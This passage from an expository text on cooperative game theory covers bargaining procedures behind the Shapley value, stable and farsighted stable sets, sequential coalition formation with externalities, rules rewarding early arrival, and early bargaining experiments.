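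Some of the results also depend on the restriction to stationary strategies. Rogna cites a 1993 theorem by Chatterjee and colleagues on superadditive games in which players take turns making offers. If the players are patient enough, every division that gives each of them at least what they could make alone is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, because players can punish one another for past offers. For the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, Krishna and Serrano showed in 1995 that the restriction is unnecessary when δ is below 1/(n − 1), which is one half for three firms. At higher values of δ, when players are seldom removed after a refusal, other divisions can also be equilibrium outcomes.

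The most serious limit is that in both the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure and the auction, every proposal goes to all the players still present, and all of them must accept. With M = 48, the Shapley value gives firms 2 and 3 a total of 37, although they can make 40 as a pair. They cannot sign a contract of their own while firm 1 is present, so they can share the 40 only if firm 1 makes a proposal, somebody refuses it and firm 1 then has to leave. The procedures therefore support the Shapley value where an agreement needs everyone's consent, as when all the heirs must approve the sale of a house, but they do not show that players would agree to it where any two firms can sign by themselves. Rogna reports that Kawamori, in 2016, let proposers choose their partners in a version where delay reduces the payoffs, and still obtained a discounted form of the Shapley value, but only for games whose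 worths meet an extra condition.

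## What others do after a group leaves

The core rules out a division if some group can do better alone, without considering how the others might respond. The bargaining set allows the others one reply, the counter-objection. Other theories consider the whole sequence of replies.

### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, the *stable set*, already takes some account of replies. One imputation *dominates* another if every member of some coalition gets more in the first and the coalition can secure those payoffs on its own. No imputation in a stable set dominates another in the set, and every imputation outside it is dominated by at least one inside.

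In the parliament where any two of three parties can share 1, the core is empty, but (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½) form a stable set. Moving from one of these to another benefits only one party, which can't force the move alone. At any other imputation, at least two parties get less than ½ and can form a majority to take ½ each.

Parties 1 and 3 can still block (½, ½, 0), for example with (0.6, 0, 0.4). But parties 2 and 3 would then prefer (0, ½, ½), which leaves party 1 with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called a stable set a "standard of behavior". In a society that accepts the standard, some coalition can block any departure from it with an imputation in the set, although each imputation in the set may itself be blocked.

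A game can have many such standards. In the same parliament, the imputations that give party 3 0.1 and split the other 0.9 in any way between the other two parties also form a stable set. In the market with one left glove, one stable set consists of all divisions that give the two right-glove owners equal payoffs, as if they were bargaining together. Every stable set contains the core, because nothing dominates a core division. The definition doesn't determine which standard a society will adopt.

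Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted "no concessions as regards existence" and had found a stable set in every case they considered. Whether every game has one stayed open until Lucas (1968), in *A game with no solution*, gave a ten-player game that has none. The players have 5 to share. Players 1 and 2 can make 1 together, as can 3 and 4, and so on up to 9 and 10, and some larger coalitions can make 2, 3 or 4. The core is nonempty and contains, for example, the division that gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered one. A stable set would have to contain the core and consistently sort the remaining imputations into accepted and rejected ones, which Lucas proved impossible.

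Stable sets are also hard to find. Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, quote Aumann's complaint that each game needs "a new tour de force of mathematical reasoning". They found a simple answer for markets in which firms hire teams of workers, each firm shares its surplus with its own team, and firms cannot pay each other. If only one assignment of workers to firms produces the largest total surplus, all the ways of sharing the surplus under that assignment that give nobody less than zero form a stable set.

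Two outcomes with the same assignment cannot dominate each other, because within each team one person's gain is another's loss. If an outcome has a worse assignment, some firm and the team it would have under the best assignment must together receive less than the surplus they could make, because otherwise the total would be at least as large as under the best assignment. That firm can therefore hire that team on terms that make them all better off.

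A stable set can exist even when the core is empty. Suppose firm A needs workers 1 and 2, firm B needs workers 2 and 3, and firm C needs workers 3 and 1. The first two teams produce 1 and the third produces 1.1. Firm C should hire, but the core is empty because firm A could offer worker 1 almost 1, firm B could offer worker 3 the same, and 1.1 is too little to match both offers. The stable set contains every split of the 1.1 among firm C and its two workers, so it determines who works where but not what they are paid. If all three teams produce exactly 1, no stable set exists, but such ties are rare.

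In some allocation problems, as in convex games, the core is a stable set. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core in Mixed-Ownership Object Allocation* (2026) proves this for the *exclusion core*, a version of the core for problems in which people receive objects instead of money. For any allocation outside the exclusion core, an algorithm finds one inside that dominates it.

### Looking beyond the next move

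In 1974 John Harsanyi objected that stable sets assume short-sighted players. When parties 1 and 3 block (½, ½, 0), the theory treats their move as pointless because a further move will undo it. But a coalition may move precisely because it wants the further move. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, illustrate this with an example by Licun Xue that has two players and three states:

| State | Payoffs of players 1 and 2 | Who can move |
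|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | Player 1 can move to b |
| b | (0, 0) | Player 2 can move to c |
| c | (10, 10) | Nobody |

The only stable set contains a and c. State a belongs to it because player 1 would lose by moving to b. But if player 1 thinks one step further, they will move to b anyway, because player 2 will then move to c, which player 1 prefers to a.

A *farsighted objection* to a state is a chain of moves in which every coalition that moves prefers the final state to the one it leaves, even if its own move makes it worse off at first. A *farsighted stable set* meets the two conditions for a stable set, with farsighted objections in place of domination. In Xue's example, the farsighted stable set contains only c.

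This definition can make players too optimistic. Suppose player 2 can also move from b to a fourth state, d. In the first row of the next table, player 2 prefers d, where player 1 gets nothing, so player 1 should stay at a. In the second row, player 2 prefers c, so player 1 should leave.

| Payoffs at c | Payoffs at d | Farsighted stable set | Largest consistent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (0, 20) | c, d | a, c, d |
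| (10, 20) | (0, 10) | c, d | a, c, d |

The farsighted stable set excludes a in both cases, because player 1 may hope for c. In 1994 Michael Chwe proposed a more cautious solution. A state belongs to a *consistent set* exactly when every move away from it might end at a state in the set where at least one of the movers is no better off than before. Chwe's solution is the largest consistent set, which contains all the others. It includes a in both cases, because player 1 may fear d. Neither solution uses the fact that player 2 will choose the better state.

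Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, required each coalition to make the best move open to it and allowed other coalitions to intervene. They gave conditions under which a farsighted stable set survives these requirements. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma in their proof and showed that an additional condition repairs it. The condition is that when some members leave a coalition, what happens to the rest does not depend on the situation of players outside that coalition.

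### A link between foresight and the core

Harsanyi kept a convention from the older theory in which a coalition that moves to a new imputation also fixes everybody else's payoffs. This is harmless if only the next move counts, but it gives strange results when players are farsighted. Suppose that any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can make 2, all three can make 6, and player 4 adds nothing to any coalition. From (2, 2, 2, 0), player 4 can leave and impose (6, 0, 0, 0). Player 2 can then impose (0, 0, 0, 6), after which players 1 and 2 move to (1, 1, 0, 4), which gives them the 2 they can make together. Everyone who moved ends with more than they had just before moving, and player 4 gets 4 despite adding nothing to any coalition.

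*The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2015) limits a departing coalition to choosing how to divide its own worth, while coalitions it doesn't touch carry on as before. As a result, farsighted stable sets are closely linked to the core. In a superadditive game, any division that gives every smaller coalition strictly more than its worth is a farsighted stable set by itself, and no division outside the core can be one by itself.

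The division (6, 16, 26) with M = 48 illustrates the reasoning. If firms 2 and 3 have formed a pair and taken 20 each, firm 3 leaves because it expects to end up with 26. All three firms are then alone with nothing and are willing to sign at (6, 16, 26). The same happens from any other starting point. Every smaller coalition receives more in total at (6, 16, 26) than it can make, so some member always expects to gain by leaving and does so.

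The equal division cannot attract players in this way. If firms 2 and 3 have formed a pair and taken 20 each, neither wants to return to 16, and firm 1 cannot break up the pair.

Foresight therefore supports almost every point in the core but does not determine which one the players reach. If everybody expects (6, 16, 26), they will reach it, and the same is true of (7, 16, 25). Foresight also gives a solution for Lucas's ten-player game, where the division into payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 is a farsighted stable set by itself.

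When no single division forms a farsighted stable set by itself, several together may, as the three divisions in the parliament example do. In the market with one left glove, Ray and Vohra found that each farsighted stable set consists of all the divisions that give the left-glove owner a fixed amount c and split the rest between the right-glove owners in any way, where c can be any amount strictly between 0 and 1. Their result assumes that when somebody leaves a coalition, the remaining members' payoffs all rise, all fall or all stay the same. If the left-glove owner holds out for more than c, the right-glove owners can withdraw together and leave him with nothing until he agrees to c. The core does not include this power to hold out together, and the core division, which gives him everything, is in none of these sets.

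These sets disappear if all three owners together can make even slightly more than 1. Each remaining set then consists of a single core division, which gives the left-glove owner almost everything. Ray and Vohra show that a game without side payments, with the same cycle of preferences as x, y and z, has neither a stable set nor a farsighted stable set. They conjecture that every game with side payments has a farsighted stable set.

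### Moving in real time

Farsighted objections compare only the first and last states, so they leave out how long each step takes and who may act next. Ray and Vohra's survey describes a process that includes both. Players receive a payoff at every date and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. At each date a rule selects a coalition, which may change the current arrangement if all its members gain over time. The process defends the core under these conditions:

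- What a coalition can make does not depend on how the other players organize themselves.
- The game is superadditive, and any average of two payoff lists that a coalition can reach is also within its reach. With side payments the second part always holds.
- Coalitions can only split. Players who have separated never join up again.
- Every group inside an existing coalition can leave and divide its worth as it likes, without changing the payoffs in coalitions it doesn't touch.
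- At any given arrangement, each such group gets at most one chance to leave, and the arrangement becomes permanent once all of them have declined.

An arrangement of all the players then lasts in every equilibrium exactly when its division is in the core. Suppose a coalition T considers leaving a core division. Its members can work only with one another afterwards, so they have at most v(T) to share at every later date. Their average total over time is therefore also at most v(T), which is no more than the core division gives them, so they cannot all gain.

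If a division is not in the core, a smallest coalition that can block it can leave and agree on a new division that gives each of its members more. No smaller group within this coalition could block the original division, so none will want to leave the new one. Outsiders can't affect the new division either, so the gain is permanent.

This result identifies the agreements that last, but it does not show that players will reach one. With M = 48, if firms 2 and 3 leave the equal division, firm 1 can never rejoin them, so the extra 8 that requires all three firms is lost. If firms could rejoin, two of them might leave in order to return on better terms, and v(T) would no longer limit their later payoffs.

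A model of political power by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Ray and Vohra describe, shows why every group must be able to leave. Three politicians with power 4, 5 and 6 govern together and divide a total payoff of 1 in proportion to their power. A group with more than half the power of the current government can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third and increase both their shares, so the arrangement is not in the core. But the stronger of the two would then hold most of the new government's power and could expel the weaker. The weaker politician in each pair foresees this and refuses, so all three stay. The rule that no politician can seize power directly from the other two protects the arrangement.

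### Paths that lead to the core

If players can regroup freely, they can reach the core even when no coalition checks whether it will still be better off at the end. In the 1970s the economists Jerry Green and Allan Feldman studied Edgeworth's recontracting, in which coalitions keep replacing the current outcome with one that their members prefer. They and later authors constructed processes that lead from any outcome outside the core to one inside it.

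Béal, Rémila and Solal proved that in a game with side payments, n players can always reach a non-empty core in at most n − 1 steps, where each new division dominates the last. From (16, 16, 16) with M = 48, firms 2 and 3 can reach the core in one step by moving to (8, 18, 22). But they might also choose (8, 20, 20), which firms 1 and 3 can block. Players don't have to take a short path, and a sequence of dominating divisions can also cycle.

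*Attraction of the Core and the Cohesion Flow* (Laplace Mermoud, 2025) describes a process in which the division changes continuously. Each coalition with a positive excess pushes the division in the direction that raises the coalition's total payoff fastest, with a strength equal to its excess. The division follows the sum of these pushes. The sum of the squares of the positive excesses keeps falling, so the division never returns to an earlier point. If the core is not empty, every path leads to it.

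The path starts at (16, 16, 16) with M = 48, where only firms 2 and 3 push, so firm 1's payoff falls twice as fast as each of theirs rises. After (12, 18, 18), firms 1 and 3 have less than the 30 they can make together, so they push as well. The path then approaches (8, 18, 22), a corner of the core. It stops at the edge of the core because nobody has a complaint left, so it tends to end at different divisions from the kernel and the nucleolus. This process also assumes that players respond to the total pressure of all complaints, which may suit a mediator better than firms that can sign contracts in pairs.

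### When coalitions affect one another

So far, outsiders could respond to a departure but could not change what the departing group makes. In a market they often can. Suppose that three other firms sell the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 14 minus their total output. If m separate sellers compete, each makes a profit of 144/(m + 1)². A cartel counts as one seller, and its members share its profit equally:

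| Arrangement | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in one cartel | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Firm 1 alone, firms 2 and 3 together | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| All separate | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A firm that leaves the cartel raises its profit from 12 to 16, because the other two still hold back output, which keeps the price up. But each of those two then earns 8 and could earn 9 by ending their partnership, which would cut the first firm's profit to 9 as well. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel.

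The core cannot describe this, because it needs one worth for each coalition. The worth of firm 1 now depends on what firms 2 and 3 do. A *partition function* records this by giving a coalition a separate worth for each way the others may group themselves. To obtain a core, we have to assume one response, and the answer depends on the assumption:

| Assumed response of those outside | Worth of one firm | Worth of a pair | Core |
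|---|---|---|---|
| They flood the market | 0 | 0 | Every split of the 36 |
| They work together | 16 | 16 | Empty |
| They all separate | 9 | 16 | Every split that gives each firm at least 9 |

The first row follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition of worth. Ray and Vohra see little reason for a cartel to fear that outsiders would destroy their own profits. The second row is also implausible here, because the remaining pair gains by separating.

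In 1997 Ray and Vohra proposed working out how the others respond instead of assuming it. If coalitions can only split, the arrangement where everyone is separate must last. We can then work backwards to larger coalitions, asking for each one where a departure would end. For three firms, this gives the full cartel.

But foresight doesn't always protect cooperation. Suppose five firms face the same price and cost, so that each gets 7.2 in a full cartel. If one leaves, the other four get 4 each if they stay together and 4.5 each if they divide into two pairs, so they divide. The pairs last because a firm that left its partner would cause the other pair to break up too, and everyone would get 4. The firm that left the cartel ends up with 9, more than the 7.2 it got as a member, so the full cartel does not last.

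Other authors have tried to keep something like the core in these games. *A farsighted stable set for partition function games* (Chander, 2015) defines farsighted stable sets that each contain one payoff list and calls their union the strong core. The strong core is the same as the ordinary core when coalitions do not affect one another.

*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) instead assumes short-sighted players who care about how everybody is grouped. When some members leave a coalition, those left behind become single. The core can be empty, but not if two requirements are met. All the players must agree on which few arrangements are best, though they need not agree on the order, and for any two of these arrangements, each must contain a coalition that prefers it to the other. The core then consists of exactly these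 arrangements. If the players also care about their own coalition first and about the others only to break ties, the core has a single arrangement, and short-sighted moves can reach it from any other.

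## Coalitions that form step by step

Theories about how outsiders respond to a departure address whether an agreement will last, but most don't explain how the players reach it. With M = 48, somebody has to propose a contract for all three firms before anyone can sign it, and it isn't obvious that any firm would want to.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, criticizes the core because it gives no forecast when it is empty, and because the players may end up outside it even when it is not. Looking only at divisions of v(N) also assumes that negotiations produce the largest possible total. The usual defence of that assumption comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that such negotiations always end efficiently and that bargaining power affects only the shares. Models in which coalitions form one at a time can be used to test his claim. They still assume that contracts are binding,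 but let the players decide which ones to sign.

### One proposal at a time

*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) introduced the standard model. One player proposes a coalition that includes the proposer, and a division of its worth. The other members accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, the coalition exits with its worth and the remaining players continue bargaining. Once a coalition has formed, no one can leave or join it.

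A refusal delays agreement by one round, and each player values a payoff one round later at only δ times its amount, where δ is a little below 1 if the players are patient. The first player to refuse makes the next proposal. Akira Okada's 1996 version instead picks each new proposer at random, with equal probability, from the players still present. Both versions restrict the players to stationary strategies.

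The choice between the two rules hardly matters when only the full group can earn anything. Ray and Vohra show that patient players then share equally, as long as a player who refuses a proposal has some chance of making the next one. The proposer's small advantage disappears as δ approaches 1.

### How the rules decide the pay

The two rules give different results in the parliament where any two of three parties can share 1. Suppose the party that refuses an offer proposes next, and let p be the proposer's share. A party that receives an offer could refuse and get p one round later, which is worth δp now. The proposer therefore offers δp and keeps p = 1 − δp, so p = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.53 and its partner 0.47, and as δ approaches 1, each party's share approaches one half.

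If a lottery picks each proposer instead, the three parties are in identical positions before each draw, so each expects one third. A party that refuses an offer can expect only δ/3, so the proposer offers one other party that amount and keeps 1 − δ/3. With δ = 0.9 the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and they approach two thirds and one third as δ approaches 1. The third party gets nothing under either rule. The partner does worse under the lottery because, after a refusal, the next proposer may choose the other party.

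Kawamori's *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (2006) treats the two rules as extreme cases of one model, in which the chance of proposing next depends on who refused. Ray and Vohra use a similar family of rules, where the refuser proposes next with probability μ and otherwise a lottery picks one of the other players. If proposers choose evenly between possible partners, the partner's share in the majority game approaches 2μ/(1 + 3μ). This is 0.4 when μ = ½ and zero when μ = 0, meaning a refuser can never propose next.

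The rule for choosing the next proposer can even determine whether players compete. In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, if whoever refuses an offer proposes next, the left-glove owner and one right-glove owner split the price almost equally. A right-glove owner who refuses a low offer can make the next proposal, so the other has no chance to undercut. If a lottery picks the next proposer, a right-glove owner who refuses risks losing the deal to the other. With δ = 0.9, the left-glove owner's expected payoff before the first draw is 0.73, and each right-glove owner's is 0.13. With δ = 0.99, these figures are 0.96 and 0.02. Patient players therefore end up close to the core under the lottery but not under the other rule.

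### When the full group does not form

Suppose every proposer in a game with n players invites everybody. Under the refuser-proposes rule, a player accepts an amount m that equals what proposing one round later would bring:

m = δ[v(N) − (n − 1)m].

As δ approaches 1, m approaches v(N)/n, so everyone gets an equal share. But a proposer could also invite only a coalition S with s members, pay the others m each and keep v(S) − (s − 1)m. This is no better than v(N)/n only if

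v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s.

Ray proves that if merging always increases the total, patient players form the full group, whoever proposes first, exactly when this condition holds for every S. Okada found the same condition for the lottery. It is stricter than having a nonempty core, because it requires the equal division to be in the core.

With M = 48, the full group makes 16 per firm, while firms 2 and 3 make 20 each as a pair. If everyone were about to accept 16, firm 3 could offer firm 2 slightly more than 16 and keep almost 24. The condition therefore fails, even though the core is a triangle of divisions, and it holds only when M is at least 60.

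Ray also gives a procedure for finding what each player can insist on when the refuser proposes next and δ is close to 1. It starts with the coalition that makes the most per member, here firms 2 and 3, who can each insist on 20. Firm 1 must then find its best partners while paying 20 to each one it chooses. It would get 0 alone, 0 with firm 2, 10 with firm 3 and 8 with both, so it can insist on 10. The three claims add up to 50, more than the 48 available, so no proposer will invite everybody.

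| M | Core | If firm 1 proposes first | If firm 2 or 3 proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Empty | 13 forms: (10, 0, 20) | 23 forms: (0, 20, 20) |
| 48 | Not empty | 13 forms: (10, 0, 20) | 23 forms: (0, 20, 20) |
| 55 | Not empty | 123 forms: (15, 20, 20) | 23 forms: (0, 20, 20) |
| 66 | Not empty | 123 forms: (22, 22, 22) | 123 forms: (22, 22, 22) |

With M = 48, the firms earn 30 if firm 1 moves first and 40 if another firm does, so a first move by firm 1 wastes even more. Between M = 50 and M = 60, whether all three work together depends on which firm proposes first. The division (15, 20, 20) is in the core. Ray proves more generally that if some proposer brings about the efficient outcome for values of δ approaching 1, the payoffs approach a core division. Waste is therefore certain when players are patient and the core is empty, but it can also occur when the core is non-empty.

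The waste arises because everyone a proposer invites gains the power to refuse. Suppose any two players can make 1 and all three can make 1.2. The proposer chooses the coalition, shares a fraction k of its worth equally among all the members, including the proposer, and keeps the rest. If k = 0, the proposer makes the efficient choice, inviting everyone and taking the whole 1.2. If k = 1, the proposer would get 0.4 in the full group but 0.5 in a pair, and so invites only one player. By Ray and Vohra's formula, the proposer switches from the full group to a pair at k = 2/3.

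An employer who can hire one or two workers faces the same problem. Output is 1 with one worker and 1.4 with two. The core is not empty and gives each worker at most 0.4. But when whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, each worker can insist on almost ½. Hiring both would leave the employer about 0.4, while hiring one leaves about ½, so one worker stays unemployed.

Bargaining can also waste time. In an example of Ray's with four players, player 1 can make 50 with any one of the others, and any two of the others can make 100 together. No other coalition makes anything. If player 1 proposes first, he would have to offer somebody almost 50 to be accepted, which would leave him almost nothing. He does better by making an offer that the others will certainly refuse. Two of them then form a pair, and player 1 splits 50 with the one who remains. Ray attaches little importance to the delay,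 since it would disappear if player 1 could pass.

Chatterjee and colleagues found more favourable results for strictly convex games, in which each player adds more to a coalition as it grows. When players are patient, these games have an efficient equilibrium whose payoffs approach the most equal division in the core.

### Coalitions that affect one another

Waste has a separate cause when one coalition's payoff depends on what the others do. Francis Bloch extended the sequential model to this case in 1996, with fixed rules for sharing each coalition's worth. Ray and Vohra (1999) let the players bargain over the shares as well. In their model, a proposal has to include a division for each way the remaining players might group themselves, since nobody knows this yet.

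When the players are all alike and the refuser proposes next, patient members of a coalition receive almost equal shares. A proposer therefore chooses the coalition size with the highest worth per head, after working out which coalitions the remaining players will form. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, three players contribute to a public good that also benefits those who pay nothing:

| Arrangement | Payoffs |
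|---|---|
| All three together | 12 each |
| One alone, two together | 16 for the one alone, 7 for each of the others |
| All separate | 6 each |

If one player leaves, the other two stay together, because they get 7 each together and 6 each apart. The first proposer foresees this, stands alone and gets 16. The three players then get 30 in total instead of 36. In the three-firm cartel, by contrast, the remaining pair would separate, so a firm would not gain by leaving.

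Here a ringleader's power to keep everything does not restore efficiency. Another of Ray and Vohra's examples has six players, and only these arrangements bring in anything:

| Coalition sizes | Worth of each coalition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 5, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |

If the first ringleader forms a trio, the next one will form a pair, which brings in 5 instead of 4 but cuts the trio's worth to 2. The first ringleader therefore forms a pair and gets 3. The next does the same, and the players end up with the lowest total of the three. No player in this example has to share anything with partners, so the loss comes entirely from the effect of one coalition on another.

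### Contracts that players can reopen

All these results assume that a coalition cannot change after it has formed. Merged companies can rarely separate easily, but a customs union can admit new members. If a coalition may admit a new member whenever all its members agree, firms 2 and 3 can first sign for 40 and then invite firm 1. Once they have signed, firm 1 can no longer persuade one of them to drop the other. The three firms then bargain over the extra 8 that firm 1 would add. Splitting it equally would give (2⅔, 22⅔, 22⅔), which leaves firm 1 with far less than it gets in any core division of the 48 that favours it.

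According to a 2007 theorem of Kyle Hyndman and Debraj Ray, which Ray and Vohra describe, renegotiation of this kind always ends efficiently if coalitions don't affect one another and a player who has nothing to lose prefers others to be better off. Coase's claim therefore holds in a weaker form, because the players still lose what they could have earned while the smaller coalition lasted.

The theorem does not extend to coalitions that affect one another. Ray and Vohra give the example of a failed partnership. Players 1 and 2 are partners and get 5 each, while player 3 gets nothing. If they all worked separately, each would get 6. But players 2 and 3 could then become partners and get 10 each, leaving player 1 with nothing. Player 1 foresees this and refuses to end the partnership, although all three would gain at first. Players 2 and 3 could pay player 1 to consent, but the payment would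 have to cover a permanent loss, and they may not have the money.

When contracts expire, coalitions can keep changing forever. Suppose that contracts in the public-good example last one period. A player who leaves gets 16, then 6 when the other two break up their pair, and then 12 again when all three sign a new contract. Over the first two periods, the player gets 22 by leaving and 24 by staying, so nobody leaves. If the player outside the pair got 19 instead of 16, a player who left would get 25. The players would then keep moving from full cooperation to a pair, to no cooperation and back, and would average 9.67 each instead of 12.

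### Players who arrive one after another

Real groups often grow one member at a time, and their members, unlike the players in the orders that the Shapley value averages over, may be able to choose when they join. If a joint venture paid each firm what its arrival added, the first firm would get nothing, so every firm would wait for another to start. With M = 48, for example, firm 1 would get 0 by arriving first but 20 by arriving after firm 2.

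Eric Maskin proposed a different process in 2003. The players arrive in some order, and the existing coalitions bid for each newcomer, who either joins one of the bidders or starts a new coalition. Suppose the founder of a coalition keeps whatever is left after paying the others. In the three-firm game with M = 48, suppose the firms arrive in the order 1, 2, 3.

If firms 1 and 2 are still separate when firm 3 arrives, firm 1 can bid up to 30 and firm 2 up to 40. Firm 2 wins by paying 30 and keeps 10, and firm 1 gets nothing. If firms 1 and 2 have already joined, nobody bids against them, so they can hire firm 3 for nothing and share 48. Firm 1 therefore pays firm 2 the 10 that firm 2 could have had by staying separate and keeps 38, so the result is (38, 10, 0). Arriving early helps here because the firms already present can avoid competing for the last one. The average over all six orders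 is (11, 16, 21), which is the Shapley value.

Maskin was mainly interested in coalitions that benefit outsiders, where the full group may not form. The public-good example shows why, if the players can pay one another. If players 1 and 2 join, player 3 could get 16 by standing alone, so hiring player 3 costs 16 and leaves them 20. If they stay separate, one of them can hire player 3 for 6, which is what player 3 would get if everyone were separate. The one who hires player 3 keeps 8 and the other gets 16, for a total of 24. Players 1 and 2 are therefore worse off by a total of 4 if they join, and no payment between them can make joining better for both.

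### Rules that reward early arrival

Firms that bid in this way have to know who is still to come. The founder of a start-up usually doesn't, and has to divide the gains as they arise. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games*, work they first published in 2024, look for a rule that shares out the whole worth of the players present after each arrival and never takes anything back. They set three aims:

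- A player's total never falls when others join.
- A player never gains by arriving later while the others keep their order.
- Each player's average over all orders is the Shapley value.

Paying the players present their Shapley values in the game among themselves removes any reason to wait, but it violates the first aim. Firms 2 and 3 would get 20 each at first, and firm 2 would have to give back 4 when firm 1 arrived. Paying each player the value their arrival adds meets the first and third aims. It meets the second only if no player ever adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it, which is the reverse of the condition for a convex game.

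Ge, Zhang and colleagues propose another rule for games in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and a larger coalition is never worth less. When the worth rises to 1, a player who is present is *critical* if the worth would fall back to 0 without them. The rule gives the whole 1 to the critical player who arrived first. If two partners are both necessary, the earlier one gets everything, so neither has a reason to wait, and each gets half on average. The researchers prove that if any rule achieves all three aims in such a game, this one does.

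In some games, including the market with one left glove, no rule can meet all three aims. In four of the six orders, only one right-glove owner has arrived when the first pair can be formed. The rule cannot depend on whether anyone else will come, so it has to be fair to these two. They are equally necessary, so the left-glove owner's average in those four orders must be one half. To reach the Shapley value of ⅔ overall, he must then get everything in the other two orders, in which he arrives last. But he can't get more than half by arriving second, because he would then do better arriving second than first. He would therefore gain by waiting for the other right-glove owner instead of arriving second. The same conflict arises in exactly those games of this kind where some group has only one critical player and that player is worth 0 alone.

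For games with other worths, they split the game into layers that are each worth 0 or a fixed amount, and apply the rule to each layer. With M = 48, the layers are 20 for any two firms, another 10 for any group with firm 3 and a partner, 10 more for any group with both firms 2 and 3, and a last 8 for all three. The table compares this rule with bidding for newcomers:

| Order | Bidding for newcomers | First critical firm |
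|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (38, 10, 0) | (28, 10, 10) |
| 1, 3, 2 | (28, 0, 20) | (38, 0, 10) |
| 2, 1, 3 | (0, 48, 0) | (0, 38, 10) |
| 2, 3, 1 | (0, 38, 10) | (0, 48, 0) |
| 3, 1, 2 | (0, 0, 48) | (0, 0, 48) |
| 3, 2, 1 | (0, 0, 48) | (0, 0, 48) |
| Average | (11, 16, 21) | (11, 16, 21) |

The first-critical rule removes most, but not all, of the reason to wait. If firm 3 arrives between firms 2 and 1, it gets nothing, but it would get 10 by waiting until last. This happens because the layer with firm 3 and a partner has the same structure as the glove market. Nobody has yet found the exact conditions under which some rule meets all three aims in games with more than two possible worths.

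Each player arrives only once, so payments that are fair on average over all orders can also leave a player with nothing. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) therefore divides the 1 among all the critical players. Equal shares would again give players a reason to wait. Suppose a project needs Ann, Ben and either Cat or Dan. If Cat, Ann and Ben arrive in that order, all three are critical and get one third each. If Ben waits until Dan has arrived, Cat is no longer critical, and Ben gets half. The paper's rule prevents this by fixing the last critical player's share as if he had arrived as early as possible behind another critical player. Ben then gets one third whether he waits or not, and if he waits, Ann gets the other two thirds. Among rules that meet the three aims and never favour the later of two interchangeable players, this one keeps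 the payments closest to the Shapley value on average.

Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025), in *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, drop the Shapley value and instead require that players who contribute receive something and have a reason to stay. They give rules that do this and reward early arrival in general games. Sharing costs is easier than sharing gains, and *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing* (2025) gives a rule that meets all three aims whenever adding a player never lowers the total cost.

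All these rules assume that everyone joins a single group. In Zhang, Saha and colleagues (2025), *Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games*, each newcomer may also start a new group, and chooses whichever option pays most at that moment. If payments are final, no rule can guarantee more than 3a/b of the largest possible total, where a and b are the smallest and largest worths a group can have and b is at least 3a. When worths range from 1 to 30, this limit is a tenth. The paper's own rule guarantees half of the largest possible total or 3a/b of it, whichever is smaller, so little room for improvement remains. A newcomer who adds almost nothing on arrival may be essential to a large gain later, but a rule with final payments can attract them only with the gain available when they arrive.

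## What people do in experiments

Experimenters can test these theories by telling people what every coalition could earn and letting them bargain. The results bear on which coalition forms, how its members split its earnings, and what people with nothing at stake consider a fair split. A solution can predict one of these well and another badly.

John Nash, John Milnor, Gerhard Kalisch and Evar Nering ran some of the first such experiments in 1952 at RAND, a research institute in California, and published them in 1954. Groups of players talked freely, formed coalitions and agreed on how to share the proceeds, often evenly. *An Experiment on the Nash Program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the outcomes also depended on the players' personalities and on where they sat around the table. According to a biography of Nash quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015),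 the results weakened the designers' confidence in game theory, and Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction.

In the early 1960s Maschler tested the bargaining set in experiments with high-school pupils in Israel. Weak players sometimes got more than the bargaining set allows, because they refused to compete with each other for a strong partner. He concluded that a coalition's power should also depend on how much it can make the others lose by refusing to cooperate.

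### One indispensable player

*Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining* (Murnighan and Roth, 1980) reports a test of the glove market on 250 male students, with shoes in place of gloves. One player in each group owned a right shoe, and the others each owned a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points. There were ten groups of each size from three to seven players. The players sat behind partitions and wrote their offers on slips of paper, and each group made ten deals in a row. In half the groups, players could also send each other written messages.

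The core gives the right-shoe owner all 100 points in every group. The Shapley value gives this player 100 − 100/n in a group of n, which rises with the number of rivals on the other side. The right-shoe owners' average points were:

| Players | Without messages | With messages | All groups | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 62.8 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
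| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 87.1 | 85.7 |

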